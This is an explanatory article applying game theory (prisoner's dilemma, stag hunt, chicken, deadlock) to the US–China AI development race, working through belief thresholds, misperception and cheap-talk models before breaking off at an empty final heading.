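# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken as models of the US–China AI contest

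## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Each government can let its companies build more powerful systems as fast as possible or hold them to a slower, safer course. The outcome of either choice depends partly on what the other government does. Writers on AI policy therefore often describe the contest with game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent decisions, but they disagree about which game it is.

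Writers most often model the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, called it "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in remarks published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, and Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, applies the label to military AI. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think the contest looks more like a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, takes a similar view of cases where the danger from AI is high enough. A few writers also consider chicken, in which a joint race is the worst outcome for both, or deadlock, in which both sides would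 sooner race than hold back together. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, compares all four. Which game applies determines what an agreement to hold back would need in order to last, and how much a state loses by misjudging its rival.

### The contestants in late 2026

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that American companies build the most advanced models, using the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while Chinese companies aim for wide adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download. US export controls keep the best chips out of China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the best American models two to three months ahead of the best Chinese ones, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months. President Donald Trump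 has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins". In September 2026 the heads of three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for a slower pace. Later that month Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the American account announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these measures would not restrain development on either side and include no verification or enforcement.

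### How to read the matrices

A game in this sense consists of players, choices and payoffs. The players here are the two governments. Each chooses either to restrain, which means keeping to a safe pace or pausing, or to race, which means building as fast as possible. That makes four possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number for how much a player likes one of them. Four letters name the payoffs from a player's own point of view: R when both restrain, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it restrains alone while the rival races. (The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff.)

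In the matrices below, 3 is a player's best outcome and 0 is its worst. For most purposes only the order of the payoffs matters, so a 3 need not be three times as good as a 1. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. Both sides choose once, simultaneously, and know the whole matrix.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for both. Readers can find the equilibria by checking each cell of the payoff table to see whether either player would gain by switching while the other stays put.

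### Prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Albert Tucker later gave it its name and its story. In the story, the police question two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each serves one year in prison; if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years, though they would have served only one if both had kept silent.

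**Matrix 1. Prisoner's dilemma (T 3, R 2, P 1, S 0)**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for the United States, and also for China because the matrix is symmetrical. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each side 1, although each would get 2 if both restrained.

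The argument for this ranking depends on the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, that a state a few months behind might stay behind for good, and that any arms control arrangement would therefore be extremely unstable. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that both governments may understand that the technology is unsafe and still race, because each is more afraid of the other getting there first. The two governments can therefore fear the technology and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each fears its rival more.

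In this game both sides want an agreement, but both would break it. Mutual trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back gains most by racing. An agreement therefore needs enforcement that changes the payoffs. If a treaty could take 1.5 points from a state that raced while its rival kept the bargain, T would fall from 3 to 1.5, below the 2 that each side gets from joint restraint, and neither would want to be the first to cheat. The penalty has to be large enough, and somebody has to be able to detect the cheating and impose it.

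### Stag hunt

The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if every hunter stays at his post. When a hare runs past, any hunter can catch it alone, but if he leaves, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so nobody has reason to leave unless he suspects that someone else will. The game is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma.

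**Matrix 2. Stag hunt (R 3, T 2, P 1, S 0)**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 for restraint and 2 for racing, so it chooses restraint. If China races, the United States gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing, so it races. Each side's best choice now depends on what the other does, so neither has a dominant strategy. Joint restraint is an equilibrium because a state that raced alone would drop from 3 to 2. Joint racing is also an equilibrium because a state that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. Two governments can therefore end up racing even though both rank joint restraint first.

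This ranking holds only if a state prefers joint restraint even to an uncontested lead. People who hold this view usually argue that if fast development carries a real chance of an AI system escaping human control, a state that wins the race exposes itself to that risk, and the lead may not be worth it.

An agreement here needs assurance more than punishment. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, though Wagman still wants enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual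 restraint is the rational choice for each state. That can't be true in Matrix 1, but it is true in Matrix 2 if each state expects restraint from the other.

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* mistakenly describes cooperation as the dominant strategy in a stag hunt. Against a racing rival, restraint yields 0 and racing yields 1, so restraint is the best choice only if the rival also shows restraint. If restraint were dominant, each government could choose it without knowing the other's plans.

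### Chicken

In the original version of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve is the "chicken". The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the game to the nuclear brinkmanship of the 1950s, in which each side pressed its demands by letting the danger of war grow. Cold War scholars such as Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis later studied how rival states drift into arms races that neither can leave on its own, and much of the current argument about AI draws on their work.

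**Matrix 3. Chicken (T 3, R 2, S 1, P 0)**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 2 for restraining and 3 for racing, so it races. If China races, the United States gets 1 for restraining and 0 for racing, so it restrains. Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing. A joint race is not one either, because either side could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by restraining. The two equilibria in fixed choices are the outcomes where one state races and the other restrains.

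The game has another equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random with probabilities that depend on the size of the payoffs. If China races with probability *q*, restraint gives the United States an average of 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*, while racing gives it 3(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one half. If both sides race half the time, both race in one case out of four, and each averages 1.5, which is less than the 2 each would get if both held back.

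Reaching an agreement to hold back is then a contest of nerve. Each government wants to convince the other that it will race regardless, because a rival that believes this will give way. A driver in a game of chicken might do the same by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The danger is that both governments commit themselves in this way and neither can then back down.

Chicken describes the AI contest only if a state would rather lose than race alongside its rival. That might be the case if two rushed programmes were far more dangerous than one. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* describes a moment when both countries have built a superintelligent system but not released it, and don't know whether it will do good or harm. Such moments will probably be rare, according to the essay, because developing a technology offers many chances to coordinate, while chicken depends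 on a single moment. Babic and Wong reject the comparison for a different reason. The drivers in their example compete for something only one can have, whereas many people can use the same AI model at once, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek give theirs away. This is a fair point about today's software, but it has less force if the first superintelligent system would bring lasting military dominance, which two rivals can't share.

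### Deadlock and harmony

**Matrix 4. Deadlock (T 3, P 2, R 1, S 0)**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, if China restrains, the United States gets 3 from racing and 1 from restraint. If China races, the United States gets 2 from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing is the dominant strategy for both sides and the joint race is the only equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But in deadlock each side prefers the joint race, which gives it 2, to joint restraint, which would give it 1, so neither has any interest in an agreement, even one that would prevent cheating. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* associates this game with optimism, where both countries expect AI to turn out well and expect cooperation to make it only slightly safer.

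Someone who sees two states racing can't tell from that alone whether they are in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt.

The opposite of deadlock is harmony, in which each side does better by holding back, no matter what the other does, so both hold back without an agreement.

Each of the other three games differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap in the payoff ranking, and most disagreement over which label fits is about one of these swaps. Swapping T and R gives a stag hunt, in which a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Swapping P and S gives chicken, in which a state would rather lose to its rival than race against it. Swapping R and P gives deadlock, in which a state prefers a mutual race to joint restraint.

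The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose the United States has the payoffs of Matrix 4 (deadlock) and China those of Matrix 2 (stag hunt). The United States races whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but against a rival that is racing it does best to race too, and it gets 1 instead of 3. Mutual restraint therefore fails even if only one country has deadlock payoffs, and a country that feels sure of winning is more likely to have them.

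### What "restrain" and "race" could mean

Writers who draw these matrices often have different policies in mind, and the payoffs change with the policy.

The strictest meaning of restraint is a pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable than people, with not building it at all. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, treats restraint as a moratorium on ASI and concludes that racing is not always the dominant strategy. If both sides pause, they avoid the danger but forgo the prize for as long as the pause lasts. A state that pauses alone gives up the contest and remains exposed to whatever its rival builds.

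A slower pace involves smaller stakes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call the two choices "Baseline" and "Accelerated", where accelerating means shifting resources away from reducing risk. In their model, exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most mental work, whatever the two choose. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival can still come first, but its odds are less than even. The model also assumes that if either country accelerates, both bear the full added danger. One country therefore can't reduce the danger by being cautious alone, and it always does better to accelerate if its rival does. This rules out chicken, whatever numbers go into the model.

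The terms of a slowdown matter as much as its speed. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. A slowdown that froze the American lead could give China a lower payoff from joint restraint than from a joint race. China would then be in deadlock over that offer, but might be in a stag hunt over one that let it catch up.

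The alternative to restraint also varies between models. In the first model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Babic and Wong's stag includes commercial gains and the prevention of dangerous misunderstandings, which two governments could pursue without slowing any laboratory. Their argument may well be right about trade and crisis management without settling whether either state would give up a lead in superintelligence.

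Restraint can also mean doing more safety work without slowing down. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. If a safety measure causes little delay and protects the country that adopts it, that country should adopt it whatever its rival does, and the game is harmony. The same two governments could still be in a prisoner's dilemma over a pause. If the safety work causes months of delay and the lead is only two or three months, the choice starts to resemble a slowdown again.

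## What misjudging the rival costs in each game

Neither government can be certain what the other will do, so each must act on an estimate. How confident a state must be before restraint makes sense depends on which game it is in. In a stag hunt or chicken, it also depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Let *q* be the probability, in a state's own estimate, that its rival will restrain. (The chicken example above used *q* for the probability of racing.) If the state restrains, it gets R with probability *q* and S with probability 1 − *q*. If it races, it gets T with probability *q* and P with probability 1 − *q*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

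*q*R + (1 − *q*)S ≥ *q*T + (1 − *q*)P,

which rearranges to

*q*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *q*)(P − S).

In a stag hunt both differences are positive. R − T is what a state gains by matching its rival's restraint, and P − S is what it loses by restraining while the rival races. Solving for *q* gives the belief threshold:

*q* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In Matrix 2 both differences equal 1, so the threshold is one half, and a state that is 50% confident in its rival can choose restraint. Suppose falling behind is much worse, so S is −8 instead of 0. P − S grows to 9 and the threshold rises to 90%. The order of the payoffs has not changed, so this is still a stag hunt and both sides still like joint restraint best. But a government that is 80% sure of its rival should race, because racing would bring it 1.8 on average and restraint 0.8. Calling the contest a stag hunt therefore doesn't settle whether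 restraint is wise.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) derives the same condition for states in general. In its model, a "normal" state has stag hunt payoffs, while a "bad" one always takes the hostile action, as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. If a normal state thinks its rival is too likely to be bad, it also takes the hostile action, so two normal states can end up in conflict. Below that level of suspicion, peace is possible but not certain.

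In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of *q*, because R − T is negative and P − S is positive. In Matrix 1, it is always better by exactly one point. The same reasoning applies to deadlock.

In chicken both differences are negative, which reverses the inequality. Restraint pays only when

*q* ≤ (S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

In Matrix 3 this limit is 50%, so a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to restrain. If a joint race were worth −8 instead of 0, the limit would rise to 90%. A lower payoff for a joint race therefore favours restraint in chicken, whereas a lower S favours racing in a stag hunt.

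### Risk dominance

A government that can't predict its rival's choice might treat restraint and racing as equally likely. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten based a method for choosing between equilibria on this idea. In a symmetric stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff under those odds. Joint restraint is risk dominant if the belief threshold is below 50%, or equivalently if R + S exceeds T + P. Both sums are 3 in Matrix 2, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant. Lowering S below 0 would make the joint race risk dominant, although both sides would still prefer joint restraint.

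Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, compare two stag hunts that differ only in S, the payoff for cooperating alone, which is −1 in one and −100 in the other. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other player cooperates is above 33% in the first game and about 98% in the second. Their experiments show that risk dominance doesn't reliably predict what people choose, though cooperation becomes more common as this threshold falls. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, found that the attraction of the better joint outcome and the fear of the riskier choice independently affect decisions. A government that knows only that racing is risk dominant therefore can't conclude that its rival will race.

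### The two errors in a single round

A state can distrust a rival that was going to show restraint, or trust one that was going to race. For each mistake, the table compares the state's payoff with what it would have got from its best choice against that rival.

| | Needless distrust: the rival restrains | Misplaced trust: the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt (Matrix 2)** | The state races and gets 2 instead of 3 | The state restrains and gets 0 instead of 1 |
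| **Prisoner's dilemma (Matrix 1)** | The state races and gets 3, its best outcome | The state restrains and gets 0 instead of 1 |
| **Chicken (Matrix 3)** | The state restrains and gets 2 instead of 3 | The state races and gets 0 instead of 1 |

In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses P − S, which is one point in these matrices. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, though, a state would make this error only if it had mistaken the game for another or had held back for some other reason, such as a promise.

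In chicken, a state that expects its rival to yield will race, so if its trust is misplaced, both race. Needless distrust can help, because if each side wrongly expects the other to race, both show restraint and each gets 2. This fits the political scientist Arthur Stein's point in *Why Nations Cooperate* that misperception can lead to cooperation as well as conflict, and that in many situations it doesn't affect the outcome.

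Racing needlessly in a stag hunt also hurts the rival. The state that races gives up one point, but the rival that restrained itself gets 0 instead of 3 and may be much harder to convince to show restraint next time.

### When the rival can respond

Suppose the two governments choose twice, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. In the first round, the United States holds back because it expects China to do the same, but China races. The table shows the total American payoff over both rounds and, for comparison, the payoff if the United States races in both.

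| American choices | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Race twice, and China races twice | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Restrain, then race, and China races twice | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Restrain twice, and China makes its best reply in round two | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the United States holds back for one round while China races, then switches to racing, it ends up one point down in either game. The games differ in how China responds to American restraint. In the stag hunt, if China raced out of fear and now expects the United States to keep holding back, it has no motive to exploit that restraint and will hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, China will race again because racing remains its best choice even when it is reassured.

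To recover in the stag hunt, the United States has to show restraint a second time before it has seen any from China, and the 50% threshold applies to that choice too. If it loses confidence and races, it may confirm China's original fear.

Needless distrust is harder to undo. Suppose the United States races in the first round of a stag hunt while China restrains. The United States gets 2, and China, which got nothing, races in the second round. If the United States races again, it gets 1, for a total of 3 instead of the 6 it would have got from two rounds of joint restraint. If it recognises its mistake and restrains, it gets 0 in the second round and benefits only if China later returns to restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival brings 3, then 1 once the rival retaliates. Two rounds of joint restraint would bring the same total of 4, so distrust leaves the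 United States worse off only from the third round.

In chicken, a state can be misled by its rival's past behavior. If both states hold back in the first round and each expects the other to do so again, both will race in the second and get a payoff of 0.

A long relationship can also make restraint rational in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a player in a repeated game can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. For example, each government might either always race or follow a conditional policy, under which it restrains itself until its rival races and then races for good. If there is a 60% chance of another round after each round of Matrix 1, two governments that follow the conditional policy expect 5 points each in total. One that always races against a conditional rival expects 4.5, and the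 rival expects 1.5. If both always race, each expects 2.5. These totals are ranked as in a stag hunt, and a state does better with the conditional policy if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival has adopted it. However, if both sides know which round is the last, each has reason to race in that round, which removes the reward for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first.

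### When a mistake is not cheap to correct

People sometimes argue that a player loses little in correcting a mistaken belief in a stag hunt but loses a lot in a prisoner's dilemma. The calculations above support this only for what happens after the first round, and only if there is a second round and the first loss is small enough to survive.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument about superintelligence. They hold that a race would be so dangerous, through war, loss of control and concentrated power, that the United States and China face a stag hunt. Verification could therefore be far from perfect, because each side needs only some confidence in the other, and that confidence would grow as each saw the other keep to the agreement. Their example gives each state 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race. When only one races, the two states get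 2 and 0. If the racing state gets the 2, as their argument requires, the threshold is one in nine, or about 11%. (Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, their printed matrix would give the 2 to the state that restrained, and the game would be harmony.)

The low threshold depends on S being only one point below P. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If S were −71 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would be 90%. An example elsewhere in their paper leads to the same figure. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Under these assumptions, the United States would hold back only if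 it were at least 90% confident that China would too.

Katzke and Futerman add that the threshold falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. This holds if R rises while the other payoffs stay fixed. But if P and S in Matrix 2 both fall by eight points, the gap widens from 2 to 10 and the threshold stays at 50%, because P − S is still 1. Their argument is most convincing when a state's own system would endanger it almost as much as its rival's. With R = 3, T = −6, P = −7 and S = −8, joining the race spares a state very little, so 10% confidence that the rival will hold back is enough for restraint. A very low S therefore produces a high threshold only if racing would avert much of the harm.

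Even a state that meets the threshold may get only one chance at restraint. If the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting military dominance, a state that had trusted the wrong rival could not try again. The rival's good intentions might not protect it, if they could change after the rival had won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this fear, though it uses "restraint" to mean declining to use a decisive advantage against another state's sovereignty, rather than building more slowly. The weaker state has to decide whether to start a preventive conflict while its rival still lacks that advantage, so it cannot first see how the rival will use it.

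Repeated rounds don't guarantee recovery from a misjudgment either. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated game in which two states take turns moving first and occasionally mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both sides know when this has happened, two normal states eventually settle into peace. If only the state that misread the act knows what it saw, a single error can trap them in conflict permanently. That state responds with hostility, the other doesn't know why, and each takes the other's behaviour as evidence of bad intentions.

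Suppose the payoffs are those in Matrix 2, each side begins with a 5% suspicion that the other is bad, and each misreads 1% of peaceful acts. If one side misreads a peaceful act in the first round, its suspicion rises to 84%. It responds with hostility, and the other side, which sees only that response, becomes 73% suspicious. A state moving first will take the peaceful action only if its suspicion is below about 66%, so neither makes the first peaceful move again. If the sides instead misread 5% of peaceful acts, suspicion rises only to 51% and 35%, below the limit of about 65%, and the conflict doesn't become permanent. A false alarm does more damage when errors are rare because an apparently hostile act is then stronger evidence of hostility.

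### Jervis and the security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis examined why states that want to keep what they have still arm against each other. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, a problem he called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten German trade and colonies. Jervis used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to ask when cooperation becomes more likely. He thought the strongest driver of the problem was the fear of exploitation, meaning the fear of cooperating while the other side defects and so getting S.

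Jervis pointed out that a hunter who will starve unless he eats that day may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, whereas a well-fed hunter can wait. Similarly, states that could survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack needn't respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger, and can in effect choose after seeing what the other side has done. Before the United States developed the hydrogen bomb, its officials disagreed about whether it was that secure. Opponents of a crash programme to build the bomb thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

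The same disagreement arises over AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of a race to superintelligence, includes a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the player remains safe. A government that thinks a safe loss likely and tolerable has a higher S than one that expects defeat to end its independence, so it can cooperate with less confidence in its rival.

Military technology also affects S. Where attack is easier than defence, waiting is dangerous and each side has reason to act early. Before 1914 most European governments believed that attack had the advantage, and Jervis argued that this belief added to the pressure for war. Where defence is easier, and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours as much. A state can also encourage restraint by making its rival less vulnerable. Some American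 analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. Jervis recognised that a protected rival might behave more aggressively. He thought the best arrangement was one in which a state loses little if the other side cheats once, but a great deal if cooperation collapses.

Another way to limit the loss is to divide a large bargain into small steps, so that each side risks less at a time and can check the other's conduct before taking the next step. In Matrix 2 with S = −8, this could lower the threshold from 90% if each step risked a much smaller loss than the whole bargain but kept most of the gain from cooperation. It would not help if one side could gain a decisive lead within a single step.

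Jervis gave historical examples of both errors. After the First World War, France kept a large army and responded quickly to German assertiveness, which may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. Britain was more conciliatory, partly because of how it understood the causes of the war. In the 1930s it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. That policy might have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but Jervis judged that it helped destroy Europe.

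### Mistakes about actions, preferences and the game

A government can misjudge what its rival is doing, what its rival wants, or its own position. These mistakes have different consequences, even when they all lead to a race.

The United States might misjudge China's actions, for example by believing that China is racing when it has slowed down. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to make the United States race, even if it understands Chinese preferences perfectly. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, it would not change the American choice.

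The United States could misjudge China's preferences by believing that China would exploit American restraint when it would really prefer to match it. This mistake would affect how the United States reads incomplete evidence about Chinese behaviour. Stein describes a case from the mid-1950s, when American analysts had good evidence of how many bombers the Soviet Union could build. They wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union intended to build as many as possible, and so predicted that the United States would soon fall behind. They later had to scale the forecast down.

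The third kind of mistake is to misjudge which game is being played, including one's own payoffs. If the United States is in a stag hunt but believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, no evidence of Chinese restraint will persuade it to hold back, and both countries may get 1 in every round instead of 3. If it is in a prisoner's dilemma but believes it is in a stag hunt, it may hold back once it is confident that China will too, which gives China a motive to encourage that confidence and then race. A state that mistakes chicken for a stag hunt will race when it expects its rival to race, even though it should yield.

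A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily a government can overlook one of a game's outcomes. It considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared what would happen if Britain alone built a railway, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider what would happen if neither did. Without a value for that fourth outcome, R, its readers could not tell whether Britain was in a stag hunt, where an assurance from Russia might have made the railway unnecessary, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would not.

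## How a mistaken belief about the rival can be corrected

An assurance from Russia could have spared Britain the Seistan railway only if Britain had reason to believe it. A government that wants its rival to believe it will hold back on AI faces the same problem. It can make a promise, take a step that a hostile state would avoid, or let the rival check for itself.

### Promises

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. Suppose the United States and China are in a stag hunt, each wrongly expects the other to race, and each announces that it will hold back. If each believes the other's announcement, each does best by keeping its own word, and the mistake does no harm.

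The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that neither side has grounds to believe the other's promise to restrain. In his stag hunt, each player gets 9 if both restrain and 0 if it restrains alone. A player that races gets 8 if the other restrains and 7 if the other races, so even a player that means to race gains by persuading the other to restrain. Honest and dishonest players would therefore make the same promise, and the listener learns nothing from it.

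The objection applies whenever T is higher than P, as in Matrix 2. It would not apply if a racing state didn't care what its rival did. Rousseau's hunter doesn't care, because he gets his hare whether or not the others stay at their posts. But a state racing to build superintelligence would presumably much prefer that its rival not race.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, apply two tests to a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to restrain in Aumann's game passes the first test and fails the second. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do much to help the players cooperate. A speaker that expects to be believed gets 9 by keeping the promise and only 8 by breaking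 it. The greater worry is a speaker that doubts it will be believed, or that has already decided to race.

Farrell remarked that, in this last case, Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses its action before it speaks, but less clearly so if it speaks first. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this in the laboratory, and the results suggest that the order does affect behaviour. By this reasoning, a pledge from a government that has already funded a secret crash programme deserves less weight than one from a government that has yet to decide. The listener, however, may not know whether the government has already decided.

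In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise not to race is not credible, because a state does best by racing even if the other side believes its promise. Talk can therefore help only if the rival has stag hunt payoffs, and a suspicious government doubts that it does.

### How a small doubt spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows why a government might race even if it thinks its rival is very unlikely to be determined to race. In the model, two states each choose whether to build new weapons, which corresponds to racing here. Each knows its own cost of building, *c*, but not the other's. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds pays *c* and gains *μ* if it builds alone. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses *d*, which is greater than any possible *c*. So R = 0, T = *μ* − *c*, P = −*c* and S = −*d*.

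A state whose cost is above *μ* has stag hunt payoffs. A state whose cost is below *μ* has those of a prisoner's dilemma and always builds. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, a state builds when

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

For example, let *d* be 10 and *μ* be 0.4, and let every cost from 0 to 8 be equally likely. Only 5% of possible rivals have a cost below 0.4 and always build. But a 5% risk that the rival builds is enough to make a state build if its own cost is below 0.88, which is true of 11% of possible states. Each government can work this out, so the risk it faces is at least 11%, which is enough to make 18% build. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. This reasoning leads both states to build with certainty, although neither has yet done anything and 95% of possible states like mutual restraint best.

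In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a rival is either normal or bad, and two normal states can still cooperate when each sees a 5% chance that the other is bad. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states vary by degree in how nervous they are, so fear can spread, because at each step some states are just nervous enough to start arming too.

The fear spreads to everyone if, for every possible cost *c*, the share of states with a lower cost is at least *c*/*d*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds in the example, where the share is *c*/8 and *d* is 10. It would fail if the other 95% of states all had costs between 6 and 8. A 5% risk would not lead any of them to race, so mutual restraint would again be possible, though a joint race would remain an equilibrium.

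The spread also depends on neither government knowing the other's cost. If everyone knew that the American cost was 3, China would know that the United States could tolerate a 5% risk and hold back. China could then hold back too, unless it was among the 5% of governments that always build. Openness by one government could therefore be enough to stop the spread.

### What talks can repair

Talks can work if the states with the lowest and highest costs of building send the same message. They fail if aggressive states are supposed to say "Hawk" and peaceful ones "Dove", because saying "Hawk" alarms the rival, so aggressive states would rather pass for doves. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the multiplier condition holds and the messages only separate states below a single cost cutoff from those above it, both states still build with certainty.

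| Cost of building | Message | What the state then does |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ("very tough") | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly low ("fairly tough") | Hawk | Restrains if the rival also says "Hawk", otherwise builds |
| Higher ("normal") | Dove | Restrains if the rival also says "Dove", otherwise builds |

Very tough states say "Dove" because that makes the rival least likely to build. Normal states say it because "Hawk" would draw them into more arms races. Fairly tough states say "Hawk" because they care most about matching the rival, and saying it lets them learn for certain what the rival will do. Since fairly tough states don't say "Dove", fear no longer spreads step by step from the very tough states to the normal ones. A normal state can then trust a rival that also says "Dove", even though some states that say it are lying.

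Baliga and Sjöström prove that talks of this kind can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if states that always build are rare enough. They must be very rare. In the example where 5% of states always build, the equations give mutual restraint 44% of the time, a joint race 32% and one-sided building 24%. If a lower *μ* cuts that 5% to 0.1%, mutual restraint rises to 86%. Without talks, it would be zero in both cases. But two governments may not settle on this equilibrium. The same messages support another one with less restraint, and both sides can always ignore what they hear.

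In this model, any talks that prevent some arms races must also let the most aggressive states deceive and exploit some peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström compare two British approaches to Germany. In 1912 Britain made friendly overtures about naval building, Germany responded with hostility, and an arms race followed. In 1935 Britain made similar overtures and got a naval agreement that Hitler did not intend to keep.

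The result also requires *μ*, the gain from being the only one to build, to be small. Baliga and Sjöström say that their conclusions about talks don't carry over to wars where striking first brings a large advantage. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would assign most governments a high *μ*. The model would then give little reason to hope that talks alone could prevent a race.

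### Steps that a hostile state would avoid

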